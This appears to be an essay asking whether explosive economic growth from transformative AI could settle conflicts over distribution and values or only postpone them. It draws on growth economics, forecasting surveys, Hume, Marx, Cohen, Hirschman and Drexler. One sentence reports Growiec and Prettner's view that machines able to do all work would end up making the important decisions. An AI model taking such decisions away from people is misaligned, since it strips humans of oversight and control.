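# Can economic growth from advanced AI settle conflicts over values and distribution, or only postpone them?

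## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Economic growth can soften social conflict, because when total wealth increases, one group can gain without another losing. Some economists think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could raise growth far above any rate in the historical record. The question is whether enough wealth would end conflicts over money and how to live, or only postpone them.

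In an invented country, AI companies earn 100 billion dollars a year. One party, mostly wage earners, wants the state to divide half of that equally among all residents. Another, mostly shareholders, offers a tenth. The two parties also want different kinds of society. The wage earners' party wants people to teach, nurse and judge one another, and would ban machines from those jobs. The shareholders' party wants schools, hospitals and courts to use whatever works best, which it expects to be AI.

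The quarrel over the payout is a *distributional conflict*, one over who gets how much of something that all parties want. The quarrel over schools and courts is a *value conflict*, one over what is worth having or doing, and it may remain when everyone is rich. Suppose the companies' income rises fivefold, to 500 billion. If the shareholders still keep nine tenths, the wage earners get 50 billion, the sum they first asked for. That meets their demand if they wanted the money for what it buys. But if they wanted half because they think half is their due, they are now 200 billion short, up from 40 billion. The extra income also does not resolve the disagreement over who should teach the children.

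*Disagreement* means only holding opposed views, so it is milder than either conflict. The two parties could disagree about human teachers for fifty years while sending their children to different schools. Their disagreement becomes conflict when they act against each other, for example when one party passes the ban and the other defies it.

### Transformative AI and explosive growth

The growth would come from *transformative AI*, which Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, defined as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, contrasts it with artificial general intelligence, a common name for systems that can do any intellectual task a person can. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy rather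 than by its abilities, so a highly capable system that nobody used would not qualify. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, define the term more narrowly, as machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. The wider meaning is enough for questions about conflict, so here the term means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by automating most work.

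Economists use "explosive growth" loosely, for rates far above the historical ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report one threshold of 30% a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age. In some models the phrase means, more strictly, that the growth rate itself keeps rising until output becomes infinite at a finite date. Growiec and Prettner point out that no physical economy could do that. They think growth could rise towards 20 to 30% a year, the pace at which computing power has historically accumulated. US growth, by comparison, has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. An economy growing at 2% a year takes 35 years to double, compared with less than three years at 30%.

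Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out how such rates could come about. At present machines and workers complement each other. A second excavator is of little use without a second driver, so the supply of labour holds output back however much people invest. The mechanism starts when AI removes this limit by doing the workers' tasks. In the simplest case output is then

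Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, B what a worker produces in a year, and A the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Next comes reinvestment. If a machine makes half its own worth of goods each year, and its owner puts 40% of that into new machines while 5% of the old ones wear out, the stock grows by 15% a year without a single new invention. Then research speeds up too. AI that designs better machines raises A, and the growth rate climbs along with it. (Labour's share of income falls towards zero on the way.)

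Land and raw materials would slow this down, though perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which natural resources account for 5% of income and machines can partly replace them. Growth then settles at twenty times the rate of technical progress, so 1% progress a year gives 20% growth.

### The bottleneck argument

A more serious doubt concerns the tasks that machines would not take over. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links". If every task is essential to the final product, the scarcest one limits output, and unlimited quantities of everything else do not help. How tightly it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP. As long as σ is below one,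 output then multiplies by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to half of all paid work, or about a third of GDP, as a stand-in for everything people do at a computer. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises GDP by a little under a fifth. With σ at 0.5, the gain is 50%. At 0.75, output more than triples, and at 1 there is no limit. The gain therefore depends heavily on σ, and economists have not established its value. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and note that published estimates fall on both sides of one.

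Charles Jones gives a more everyday example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person must still decide what to compute.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, accept that bottlenecks exist but argue that they do not prevent explosive growth if the range of automated tasks widens fast enough. In their model, better technology in one field speeds research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation fitted to recent AI progress, fully automating software research, along with 5% automation in other sectors, is enough to produce an explosion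 within six years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* adds that a million automated researchers help only to the extent that the research can be divided into a million useful pieces. It still concludes that an explosion will probably come, but later.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because even in Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth becomes explosive once the last weak link is automated. They still disagree about how long that will take and whether humans will always do some tasks.

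### What forecasters expect

Jones and Tonetti run their model forward twice. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. But the fast run does not describe the current economy, because it starts from growth of 4.2%, about double the actual American rate. The slow run is also weak, because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the yearly advantage of machines over workers would drop from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

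Most people who give outright forecasts expect the economy to go on much as before. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Even in a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists' median forecast for growth in 2050 was only 3.5%. They gave this scenario a 14% chance, and their 80% range for growth within it ran from 1.0% to 7.0%, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey. As reasons for not expecting faster growth, the economists cited slow adoption, ageing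 populations, shortages of energy and chips, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country.

That survey closed in February 2026, and AI has advanced since then. But news of more capable systems should probably shift the growth forecasts less than one might expect, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

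Estimates in the wider literature vary more. At the low end of Karger and colleagues' review, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise annual productivity growth by about 0.07 percentage points. At the high end, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues work out three scenarios without assigning probabilities to them. US GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. When they surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI, the median answers implied an outcome close to the middle scenario. Their model leaves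 out politics, so it doesn't cover how people would react to a 32% gain that arrived together with mass unemployment.

### What AI has done to growth so far

The measured effect of the AI boom on US GDP is small. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, November 9, 2026) estimates that the boom in data-centre construction alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three quarters of that increase went on imports, which don't add to US output. Including the extra spending by shareholders who feel richer because of the stock-market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

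Both numbers describe the level of GDP after more than two years of building. An economy growing at 30% a year would add 0.3% in about four days. Both numbers also cover only the effect of spending on AI on demand, and exclude any productivity gains from AI. Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large". The estimate comes from a single model, the Federal Reserve's, and Furman warns in his notes in *What If?* that this model tends to show small responses and can understate effects.

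Other evidence points the same way. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup in American productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reaches a harsher conclusion in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% over the year to early 2026, but a measure of efficiency that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder grew by 0.07%. GDP misses some of what AI provides, such as free digital services, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek discuss in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, but it seems unlikely that the missing value amounts to an industrial revolution.

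None of this refutes the larger forecasts. Korinek and colleagues observe that small effects today are as consistent with the start of extreme change as with modest change, because their three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Still, the vast wealth in arguments about AI and conflict is an assumption, and most economists think it is unlikely to come true soon. In the rapid scenario, these economists forecast a US economy in 2050 about 25% larger than they otherwise expect. The economy has grown by roughly that much since 2016, and few people would say that US politics have become calmer.

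### What growth could do to a conflict

Two ideas from economics explain why people expect growth to help. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. In the invented country, the rise from 100 to 500 billion dollars at a fixed payout of a tenth is a Pareto improvement, provided that nobody loses a job or anything else they care about because of it. *Diminishing marginal utility* means that each additional unit of a resource is worth less to its holder than the one before. An extra thousand dollars can make a big difference to someone who earns ten thousand a year, while a millionaire may not notice it.

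Growth might resolve, defer or dissolve a conflict. To *resolve* a conflict is to meet or settle the opposed claims in a way that would hold even if growth stopped, as when the two parties agree on a payout of a quarter and keep to it through a recession. To *defer* it is to quiet it only for as long as growth, or the expectation of it, continues. For example, the wage earners might accept a tenth because the cheque gets bigger every year, then strike the first year it does not. To *dissolve* it is to end it because the parties no longer hold the opposed views or claims, as when a generation grows up with AI teachers and nobody wants the ban any more.

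While incomes are rising, nobody can be sure whether a conflict has been settled or only postponed, because the two look the same. Slumps are therefore better evidence on the question than booms.

The debate also assumes that people will still decide what happens to the output. Growiec and Prettner doubt this because they expect machines that can do all work to end up making the important decisions too. The two parties might then have nothing left to divide.

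Among those who grant the supposition, optimists hold that growth on this scale would settle most conflicts, because each side could have nearly everything it wants while taking little from the others, and would risk more by fighting than it could win. The engineer Eric Drexler makes a similar argument from the size of the possible gains. Sceptics reply that growth only postpones these conflicts. They argue that some goods, such as high rank or a particular piece of land, do not multiply with income, and that people with certain values would never say they had enough, so the old claims return as soon as growth slows or people get used to being rich. A third group objects to the aim of making disagreement disappear. They argue that people who differ about how to live catch one another's mistakes and keep any single view from ruling everyone, and that a rich society in which everyone had come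 to agree would have lost this benefit and could not replace it with wealth.

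## Would plenty remove the need for justice? Hume, Marx and their critics

The idea that enough wealth would leave people with nothing to fight over is much older than AI. In "Of Justice", a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a world where nature supplies everything anyone could want. The weather is so mild that nobody needs clothes, wild plants are delicious, and no one has to farm, sail or do any other work. Hume thought people there would be friendly and generous, but the "cautious, jealous virtue of justice" would never have occurred to them. By justice he meant mainly respect for property and the keeping of promises.

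### Hume's argument from plenty

Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Usefulness to society is the only justification for rules of property.
2. Such rules are useful because, when one person takes a thing, another usually has to go without it.
3. Under unlimited plenty nobody has to go without, because anyone who loses a thing can reach out and pick up another that is just as good.
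4. So under unlimited plenty rules of property would have no use, and therefore no justification.

Hume supported this with everyday examples. People need air and water more than anything else, yet they leave both in common wherever there is more than enough. They treat land the same way in fertile countries with few inhabitants. Where water is scarce and land is plentiful, people may own water but not land. Justice also lapses when scarcity is extreme. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will keep them alive without asking who owned it. Rules of property therefore apply in the wide range of conditions between abundance and extreme scarcity.

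Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise, which requires that the replacement be as valuable to the loser as the original was, and that nobody have to give anything up to provide it. Great wealth guarantees neither. Hume himself remarked that people can already obtain goods "in great abundance" by skill and work. He gave this as a reason why property is necessary, because people work harder when they can keep what they produce. An economy that had grown by 30% a year for decades would still need rules of property if its output came from machines and power stations that somebody had paid for. Automation would weaken Hume's reason in one respect, since machines need no encouragement to work, although the people who build them might.

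Hume also cited the poets' golden age, when the rivers flowed with wine and milk and nobody had heard of avarice, ambition or cruelty. Economic growth gives no reason to expect such a change in human nature. Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, reports the philosopher Jonathan Harrison's objection that if some people remained malicious in the midst of plenty, everyone else would still need rules for protection. At best, Hume's argument shows that plenty would remove the need for laws against theft, but not for laws against assault.

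### What Rawls added

The American philosopher John Rawls used the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions under which people need rules of justice and can keep them. Like Hume, he included moderate scarcity, meaning that people gain by working together but produce less than they ask for. He also assumed that nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else. As Tebble explains, Rawls differed from Hume mainly in his account of people's motives. Hume pointed to their limited generosity, while Rawls pointed to their different aims and their different religious, philosophical and moral beliefs, which lead them to make conflicting claims whether or not they are selfish.

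Even perfectly selfless people can need rules. Vanderschraaf (2006), in *The circumstances of justice*, describes shipwrecked survivors who care only about one another. Each leaves the little food they have for the others, so they all starve unless they agree on how to divide it.

Rawls allowed that people might one day largely overcome scarcity, but expected deep differences of belief to remain. Tebble illustrates why with a dispute over places of worship that even unlimited resources could not settle. One group's faith requires a temple in the north of the city. A rival group's faith requires a temple in the south, and its members cannot tolerate the northern one. A third group believes that nobody should build temples at all.

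Tebble concludes that scarcity does nothing to explain why people need justice. That seems too strong. The need for justice can have more than one cause, so finding another cause does not rule out scarcity, and a city with unlimited bread would have no quarrels over bread. The example is better evidence about which demands plenty cannot meet. If each group asked only for its own temple, or only to have none itself, a rich city could satisfy them all. The city in the example cannot, because some of the groups make demands about what other people may build.

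The condition about power also matters for AI. Hume imagined creatures who could reason but were too weak to resist human beings or make them feel the effects of their resentment. He wrote that people should treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures would own things only as long as people let them. Wage earners who could no longer strike because machines did their work would be closer to that position, even in a very rich country, though they would still have their votes. On Hume's account, then, transformative AI could remove one of the conditions for justice without producing the plenty that was supposed to make justice unnecessary.

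A society without rules can still face questions of justice. Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, distinguishes the need for social rules from the question of whether a standard of justice applies. Housemates who each do a fair share of the cleaning because they think it right need no rota, but we can still ask whether they divide the work fairly, and they do. Similarly, people in a rich and peaceful society might have settled what they owe one another so well that nobody has to enforce it, and plenty might have had little to do with it.

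### Marx's higher phase and Cohen's objection

Marx made plenty part of a political forecast in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 commentary on a programme drawn up by German socialists. Marx describes communism as arriving in two phases. In the earlier phase, the workers own the means of production together. Society sets aside what it needs for investment, administration, schools, health care and people who cannot work, and each worker then draws goods in proportion to the labour they have supplied.

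Marx called this arrangement "bourgeois right" because it still follows the market principle of exchanging equal values. It also measures unequal people by one standard. Two workers may each work 40 hours and draw 40 hours' worth of goods, but if one lives alone and the other feeds three children, the parent's household has only 10 hours' worth per person. A stronger or quicker worker will also draw more than a weaker one. Marx thought these defects were inevitable in a society that had only just left capitalism.

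Marx thought society could adopt the rule "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" only in the higher phase of communism. Plenty is one condition, since "all the springs of co-operative wealth" must flow more abundantly, but even for Marx it is not sufficient. People must also have escaped the division of labour that ties some to manual work and others to mental work, and have come to want work for its own sake.

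Marx also thought that socialists made too much fuss about distribution, because who gets what depends on who owns the means of production. In the invented country, he would probably have cared less about whether the payout was a tenth or a half than about the shareholders' ownership of the AI companies. As long as they own the companies, they can try to change the payout every year.

The best-known criticism of Marx's reliance on plenty came from within the Marxist tradition. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (1995), in *Self-ownership, communism, and equality*, called this reliance a "technological fix" that had served to avoid questions about justice. He traced the evasion to self-ownership, a principle Marxists had never fully given up, which holds that people have full property rights in their own bodies and abilities. If a gifted surgeon owns her abilities in this sense, it is hard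 to explain why she should work for the benefit of people who can do less, or share what she earns with them. Someone who wants equality must either force her to share or argue that she has a duty to. With unlimited plenty, the surgeon can do whatever work she likes, everyone else can take what they need from the common stock, and nobody has to decide whether she owes them anything.

In a lecture titled *Equality*, Cohen described how Marxists had thought equality was historically inevitable. They expected the workers' movement to grow until it could abolish the unequal society, and production to grow until anyone could take what they needed without depriving others. Marxists who believed this had little reason to work out why equality would be right.

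Cohen had two objections to the fix. The simpler one is that unlimited plenty will not arrive, because the planet cannot support it, so people will always have to give up some of what they want because of what others want. An optimist about AI might dispute that forecast. The other objection would hold even if the optimist were right, because people have to live together before the plenty arrives, and in those years somebody must decide who gets what. The same question arises for a shareholder as for the surgeon. A forecast that the companies' income will rise to 500 billion dollars does not settle whether wage earners are owed half of it.

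Kandiyali, in *What Makes Communism Possible?*, argues that Cohen misread Marx. On Kandiyali's reading, people under communism fulfil themselves by providing what others need, so communism would need only a fairly high level of production, and most of the change would be in people's motives. Kandiyali also finds limitless plenty unattractive in itself, and cites Rawls's remark that people who never had to think about the claims of others would miss something essential to a decent society. A good deal of work would also remain, because someone has to look after children, the old and the ill. Kandiyali does not think technology could take over this work. The invented country's wage earners and shareholders disagree about whether it could and whether it should.

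If Kandiyali is right about Marx, AI might supply the wealth needed for the higher phase of communism, but it could also make that phase harder to reach, because people cannot easily fulfil themselves by meeting one another's needs when a machine has already met them.

### Hirschman's tunnel effect

People can live in peace for a long time while postponing the question of what they owe one another. Cohen returned to this point in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). While the worse off are steadily gaining, they can settle for endless improvement instead of equality. That option disappears when average living standards fall sharply, and large gaps in wealth become harder to accept.

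*The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) offers the clearest model of how such a peace works and why it can end. Albert Hirschman, a development economist, wrote the main argument, and Michael Rothschild added a mathematical appendix. Hirschman wanted to understand why several developing countries that had seemed promising in the 1950s later fell into violence while their economies were still growing.

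Hirschman illustrated what he called the *tunnel effect* with a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes, both going the same way. A driver in the left lane feels dejected because no cars are moving. When the right lane starts to move, the driver is still stuck but cheers up at once, because the jam seems to be clearing and the left lane should move soon. The driver is pleased by what the other lane's progress suggests about their own prospects, not out of kindness towards the people in it, and for a while this pleasure outweighs envy.

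But if only the right lane keeps moving, the drivers on the left begin to suspect foul play, and eventually some cross the double line. Hirschman compared their earlier patience to "a credit that falls due at a certain date".

In Hirschman's tunnel, the mood can turn simply because time passes, without any outside shock. He contrasted this with the "J-curve" theory of revolution, according to which people rebel when a sudden slump follows a long rise. Peace that depends on hope can therefore break down during a boom. The government may have no warning, because the people who will later denounce the growth seem to be enjoying it.

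Rothschild's appendix puts this into a formula. One group's income grows at a steady rate g while the other group's income stays where it was. After t years, the well-being of the group left behind has changed by

(β + γηe^(−ht)) × g × t

Here γ is the weight that the group's members give to their own expected income, η is how strongly they at first take the others' rise as a sign that they will rise too, and h is how fast that hope fades. Their feelings about the others' wealth are represented by β, which is negative if they are envious. With the invented values γη = 0.5, β = −0.1 and h = 0.1, the group feels best after about six years. After sixteen years it feels worse than when the growth began, though its income has never fallen.

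The growth rate multiplies the whole expression, so faster growth increases both the early hope and the later resentment but doesn't change when either occurs. If the formula is roughly right, explosive growth for some would not delay resentment among the rest. This assumes that h stays the same, which it might not, since people may lose patience sooner when others are gaining very fast. It also assumes that those left behind gain nothing. Giving them a payout that rose every year would add a positive term and could outweigh a good deal of envy.

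Hirschman has better evidence for the hope than for the reversal. He cites a 1961 survey in the favelas, the poor settlements of Rio de Janeiro. Nearly half of the residents said their situation had got worse over the previous five years, and another three in ten said it was much the same. Yet most of them also said that industrial growth had benefited people like themselves, and they explained this almost entirely by the jobs other people had found. Hirschman has no follow-up survey showing the same residents losing patience. For the reversal, he relies on broader events such as the 1968 massacre of protesters in Mexico, which broke a long record of political stability.

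It is also hard to tell how much longer people will tolerate inequality while they wait for their own gains. Developing Economics' *Revisiting Hirschman's Tunnel Effect and Its Relevance for China* (2018) found the Chinese public generally satisfied despite rising inequality, but could not establish how long that would last.

The effect arises only where people left behind can see themselves in those who are advancing. If the gains go mostly to one ethnic group, one region or foreign companies, the others will suspect exploitation almost from the start. Hirschman thought this had probably happened in Nigeria and Pakistan, which had both just been through civil wars. The effect also depends on how people explain a neighbour's success, because they can hope to be next if they put it down to luck, but not if they put it down to favouritism.

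On these grounds, people may wait less patiently for their share of growth from AI than they did in earlier booms. A clerk in Rio could take a neighbour's new factory job as a sign that more jobs were coming. A clerk who has lost a job to an AI system has less reason to see the owners' profits as a sign of better prospects, and still less if the owners live abroad.

### A test for telling resolution from deferral

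People are at peace both in Hume's example, where water is so plentiful that no one claims it as property, and in the early minutes of Hirschman's tunnel, where drivers stuck in one lane wait patiently because the other lane has started moving and they expect theirs to follow. To tell such cases apart, one can ask whether the peace would last if growth stopped, if people's expectations were disappointed, or if their wants rose with their incomes.

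Growth "stopping" should mean here that incomes stay level. A famine would be an unfair test because hardly any settlement would survive a collapse, as Hume's shipwreck example suggests. Expectations need a separate question because people waiting their turn, as in Hirschman's tunnel, can lose patience while the economy is still growing. People who have all they want at today's income may also want more when their income rises.

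A peace that would survive all of this is a resolution, while one that depends on growth, on hope, or on incomes rising faster than wants is a deferral. Nobody can run this test directly, because it concerns things that have not happened, but years of flat income give some evidence, as do the opinions of people whose incomes stood still during a boom.

In a wet country, rain supplies far more water than people use, and nobody fights over it. If the economy stopped growing, the rain would still fall, and no one would be disappointed, because no one is waiting for a turn. Conflict could still arise if people came to want more water. They can only drink so much, but they might grow crops that need a lot of water or build factories that need cooling. If they did so on a large enough scale, they would need water rights, as people in dry countries already do. Unless that happens, plenty has resolved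 the conflict because the supply exceeds all the uses for water combined, and income growth played no part.

A haulage firm has 100 million dollars a year to divide between its drivers and its owners. The drivers get 20 million and strike for 30. Then trade picks up, the total rises to 150 million, and the drivers go back to work for 30 million, which is still a fifth. If trade then levelled off and their pay stopped rising, drivers who had gone back in the hope of further rises would have reason to strike again. They might strike even in a good year if the owners bought bigger cars while they were never promoted themselves. And if they had taken on larger mortgages in the meantime, 30 million would no longer seem enough. Growth has postponed the dispute, and many governments relied on this kind of postponement in the decades after the Second World War.

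The firm could instead have used the boom to agree on shares. With 150 million to divide, the owners could have agreed to give the drivers 30%, or 45 million, and kept 105 million, more than the 80 million they had before. The dispute would be resolved if both sides would keep to those shares even when the total fell back to 100 million and the owners' part to 70 million. The boom would have made the agreement easier to reach, but the peace would then depend on both sides keeping to it.

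In a dispute over abortion law, one side believes that abortion kills someone with a right to life, and the other believes that a woman has the right to decide whether to continue a pregnancy. Neither is asking for a larger income, and the dispute would continue if growth stopped, because growth neither caused nor restrained it. Higher incomes can change how often the question comes up, for instance by paying for contraception and childcare, and a new technology might change which choices exist. But each side also makes a demand about what the law should allow others to do, like the worshippers who could not tolerate a temple across the city, and no amount of money meets both demands. The dispute could still end, in a poor country or a rich one, if one side changed its mind or if both came to accept a compromise or the result of a vote.

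## Why a much larger total could make sharing easier

In the haulage firm, the boom allowed the owners to give the drivers a larger share and still make more money than before. Eric Drexler argues that AI could make bargains like this attractive to much more hostile parties, including rival nuclear powers. He made the argument in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), and again in an essay of the same title (Drexler, 2024). He calls a future "Paretotopian" if a wide range of people would strongly prefer it to the present and it leaves almost nobody worse off.

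### Drexler's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will expand the world's resources enormously, perhaps a thousandfold, and the people making decisions can see this coming.
2. Resources have diminishing marginal utility.
3. A party that tries to take nearly everything will meet opposition, and the fight could destroy the gains.
4. So each party does better to aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

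The expansion has to be fast as well as large. Drexler puts ordinary world growth at about 3.5% a year. At that rate, a 50% increase takes twelve years and a thousandfold increase takes two centuries. Two centuries is too far off to affect anyone's plans, so governments treat the total as more or less fixed. At 30% a year, the same thousandfold increase would take 26 years, and a government could weigh it in decisions made today.

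If the total grows enough, even a party that gets a small share can end up better off. Suppose two parties hold 0.5 each and the total grows to 1.5. If one of them takes 90%, the other is left with 0.15, much less than it started with. If the total grows to 1,000, the same split leaves the other party with 100, two hundred times what it had. Drexler adds that some desires are easy to satisfy completely, and that any number of people can use the same information at once, so there is less to fight over than a count of resources suggests.

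Drexler doesn't expect abundance to end all conflict. Competition for resources is only one cause of war, and he thinks the hatreds it has left behind could outlast it indefinitely. Abundance also can't give everyone the highest rank, though he thinks it would help if the poor could live very well while the rich stayed ahead of them. In the talk's example, billionaires build starships while the world's poor have orbital spacecraft. He considers the desire for power over other people a harder problem. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that "radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security."

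### A worked example

Drexler's diagrams contain no probabilities, but it is easy to add some. Two parties hold 0.5 each, and the total is about to grow to G. Each can accept half of the new total or try to take 90% of it. If the attempt fails, the fight wipes out the growth and the party is back at 0.5. Write u(q) for the value that a party places on holding q. The grab stops paying once its chance of failure exceeds

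(u(0.9G) − u(0.5G)) / (u(0.9G) − u(0.5))

The top line is what the party gains by taking 90% instead of half. The bottom line is the whole distance between success and failure. The result depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value:

| How the party values resources | Total grows 1.5-fold | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: u = q | 71% | 44% |
| Logarithmic: u = ln q | 59% | 8% |
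| Diminishing faster: u = −1/q | 47% | 0.04% |

Drexler uses the logarithmic curve, on which every doubling is worth the same. The numerator is then ln 1.8, or 0.59, and the denominator is ln 1.8G, where G is the factor by which the total grows. The denominator is 0.99 for 1.5-fold growth and 7.5 for thousandfold growth. Dividing gives the highest risk of failure a party would accept when attempting the grab, which is 59% in the first case and 8% in the second. With 1.5-fold growth, a party would therefore try even if failure were somewhat more likely than success, while with thousandfold growth it would want to be at least 92% sure of success.

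With linear values, growth helps much less. In the thousandfold case, a party could gain 400 more units but risks losing the 500 it could have had for certain, and these proportions barely change if the total grows a millionfold. The threshold never drops below 44%, which matters for people who could always use more resources to pursue their values, up to the scale of galaxies.

On the steepest curve, half of 1,000 is worth −0.002, 90% of it is worth about −0.001, and the original 0.5 is worth −2. Trying to take 90% instead of half therefore offers a tiny gain and risks a loss of almost 2, so even a 1-in-2,000 chance of failure makes it a bad bet.

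### What growth changes and what it leaves alone

On the logarithmic curve, the difference between getting half the total and getting 90% matters just as much once everyone is rich. Going from 500 to 900 is worth as much as going from 0.75 to 1.35, because both are increases of 80%. A larger total therefore doesn't make sharing easier by making that difference matter less. Drexler is imprecise about this in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he writes that the marginal utility of a greater share diminishes, although on his own curve it does not diminish as the total grows.

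A larger total does raise the value of everything else at stake. If the total grows 1.5-fold, a party that accepts half gains 0.41 in utility, less than the 0.59 it could add by grabbing more. If the total grows a thousandfold, accepting half gains it 6.9, almost twelve times what grabbing more would add. This restrains the party only because a fight could destroy the growth.

So growth gives the parties no more reason to avoid a fight if the fight would leave the growth intact. Suppose a party that fails to get 90% ends up with a tenth of the new total instead of its original 0.5. On the logarithmic curve the threshold is then 27%, whether the total has grown 1.5-fold or a thousandfold. The other two curves give different thresholds (50% and 10%), but growth doesn't change those either. Similarly, two heirs suing each other over a fund that neither can damage have no more reason to settle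 when the fund does well. A nuclear war would destroy the gains from AI, but a tax revolt, a rigged election or a hostile takeover might not, and people within one country are more likely to fight over money in those ways.

In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Drexler concedes that the logarithmic curve doesn't quite fit how people feel. Most people living on $100,000 a year, he suggests, would care far more about getting $200,000 instead than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million a year, although the curve gives the two doublings equal value. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on a person's circumstances when they judge it.

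A simpler explanation is that the real curve flattens faster than a logarithm. With u = −1/q, the smaller doubling is worth a thousand times as much as the larger one, whatever the person's point of view. If this explanation is right, people who have become rich will go on caring little about becoming twice as rich, and a peace based on this could last. But if people judge gains against what they already have, someone used to $100 million a year may want the second hundred million as keenly as they once wanted $200,000. The restraint would then fade after the wealth arrived, and growth would only have postponed the conflict.

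The argument in the footnote also depends on the parties facing, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion. This seems to me the weakest part of Drexler's case, because growth normally happens year by year and people renegotiate as they go.

A thousandfold expansion amounts to seventeen successive increases of 50%. If the parties look only one increase ahead, at each step they face the same 59% threshold and a new temptation to grab.

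### Growth does not choose the division

If two parties start with 0.5 each and the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives each of them 500, while a 90/10 split gives one 900 and the other 100. Both splits are Pareto improvements. A 90/10 split becomes one once the total has grown fivefold, because a tenth of 5 is 0.5. After thousandfold growth, even a split of 99.9% to 0.1% would double what the poorer party started with. The invented country's fixed payout of a tenth was an improvement of the same kind. Growth increases the number of divisions that leave everyone better off, but it gives no reason to choose one of them over another.

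Drexler expects a fair division because the other parties will resist anything else. But they have the same reason to avoid a fight as the party making an unfair demand: they could lose their own gains. Suppose one party demands 90% of the total. With 1.5-fold growth, the other is offered 0.15 and has nothing to lose by fighting, since the worst outcome is a return to 0.5. With thousandfold growth, it is offered 100. It could fight for 500, but if it failed it would lose nearly everything it had been offered. On the logarithmic curve, it should fight only if its chance of failing is below 23%, so a party that moves first and demands 90% might get it without a fight.

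People sometimes turn down a good offer because they find it insulting, and the wage earners who think they are owed half might do the same. Drexler hopes that expansion will reduce "concerns over competing notions of fairness". If it did, it would also remove one of the main reasons a grab is dangerous.

### Whether leaders would believe the forecast

A thousandfold expansion can't influence people who don't expect it. In the 2018 talk, Drexler said that policymakers weren't willing to discuss such prospects seriously. He proposed that researchers and unofficial diplomats work out agreements in advance, so that they would be ready when events gave governments a "hard shove". Some events since then have given governments such a push, but the typical economist in Karger and colleagues' survey still expects growth far short of explosive, even if AI becomes very capable.

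The prospect of a huge expansion is a weaker deterrent to a leader who is less than fully convinced of it. A leader with logarithmic values who sees a one in ten chance of a thousandfold expansion, and otherwise expects 1.5-fold growth, would still attempt the grab at up to a 36% chance of failure.

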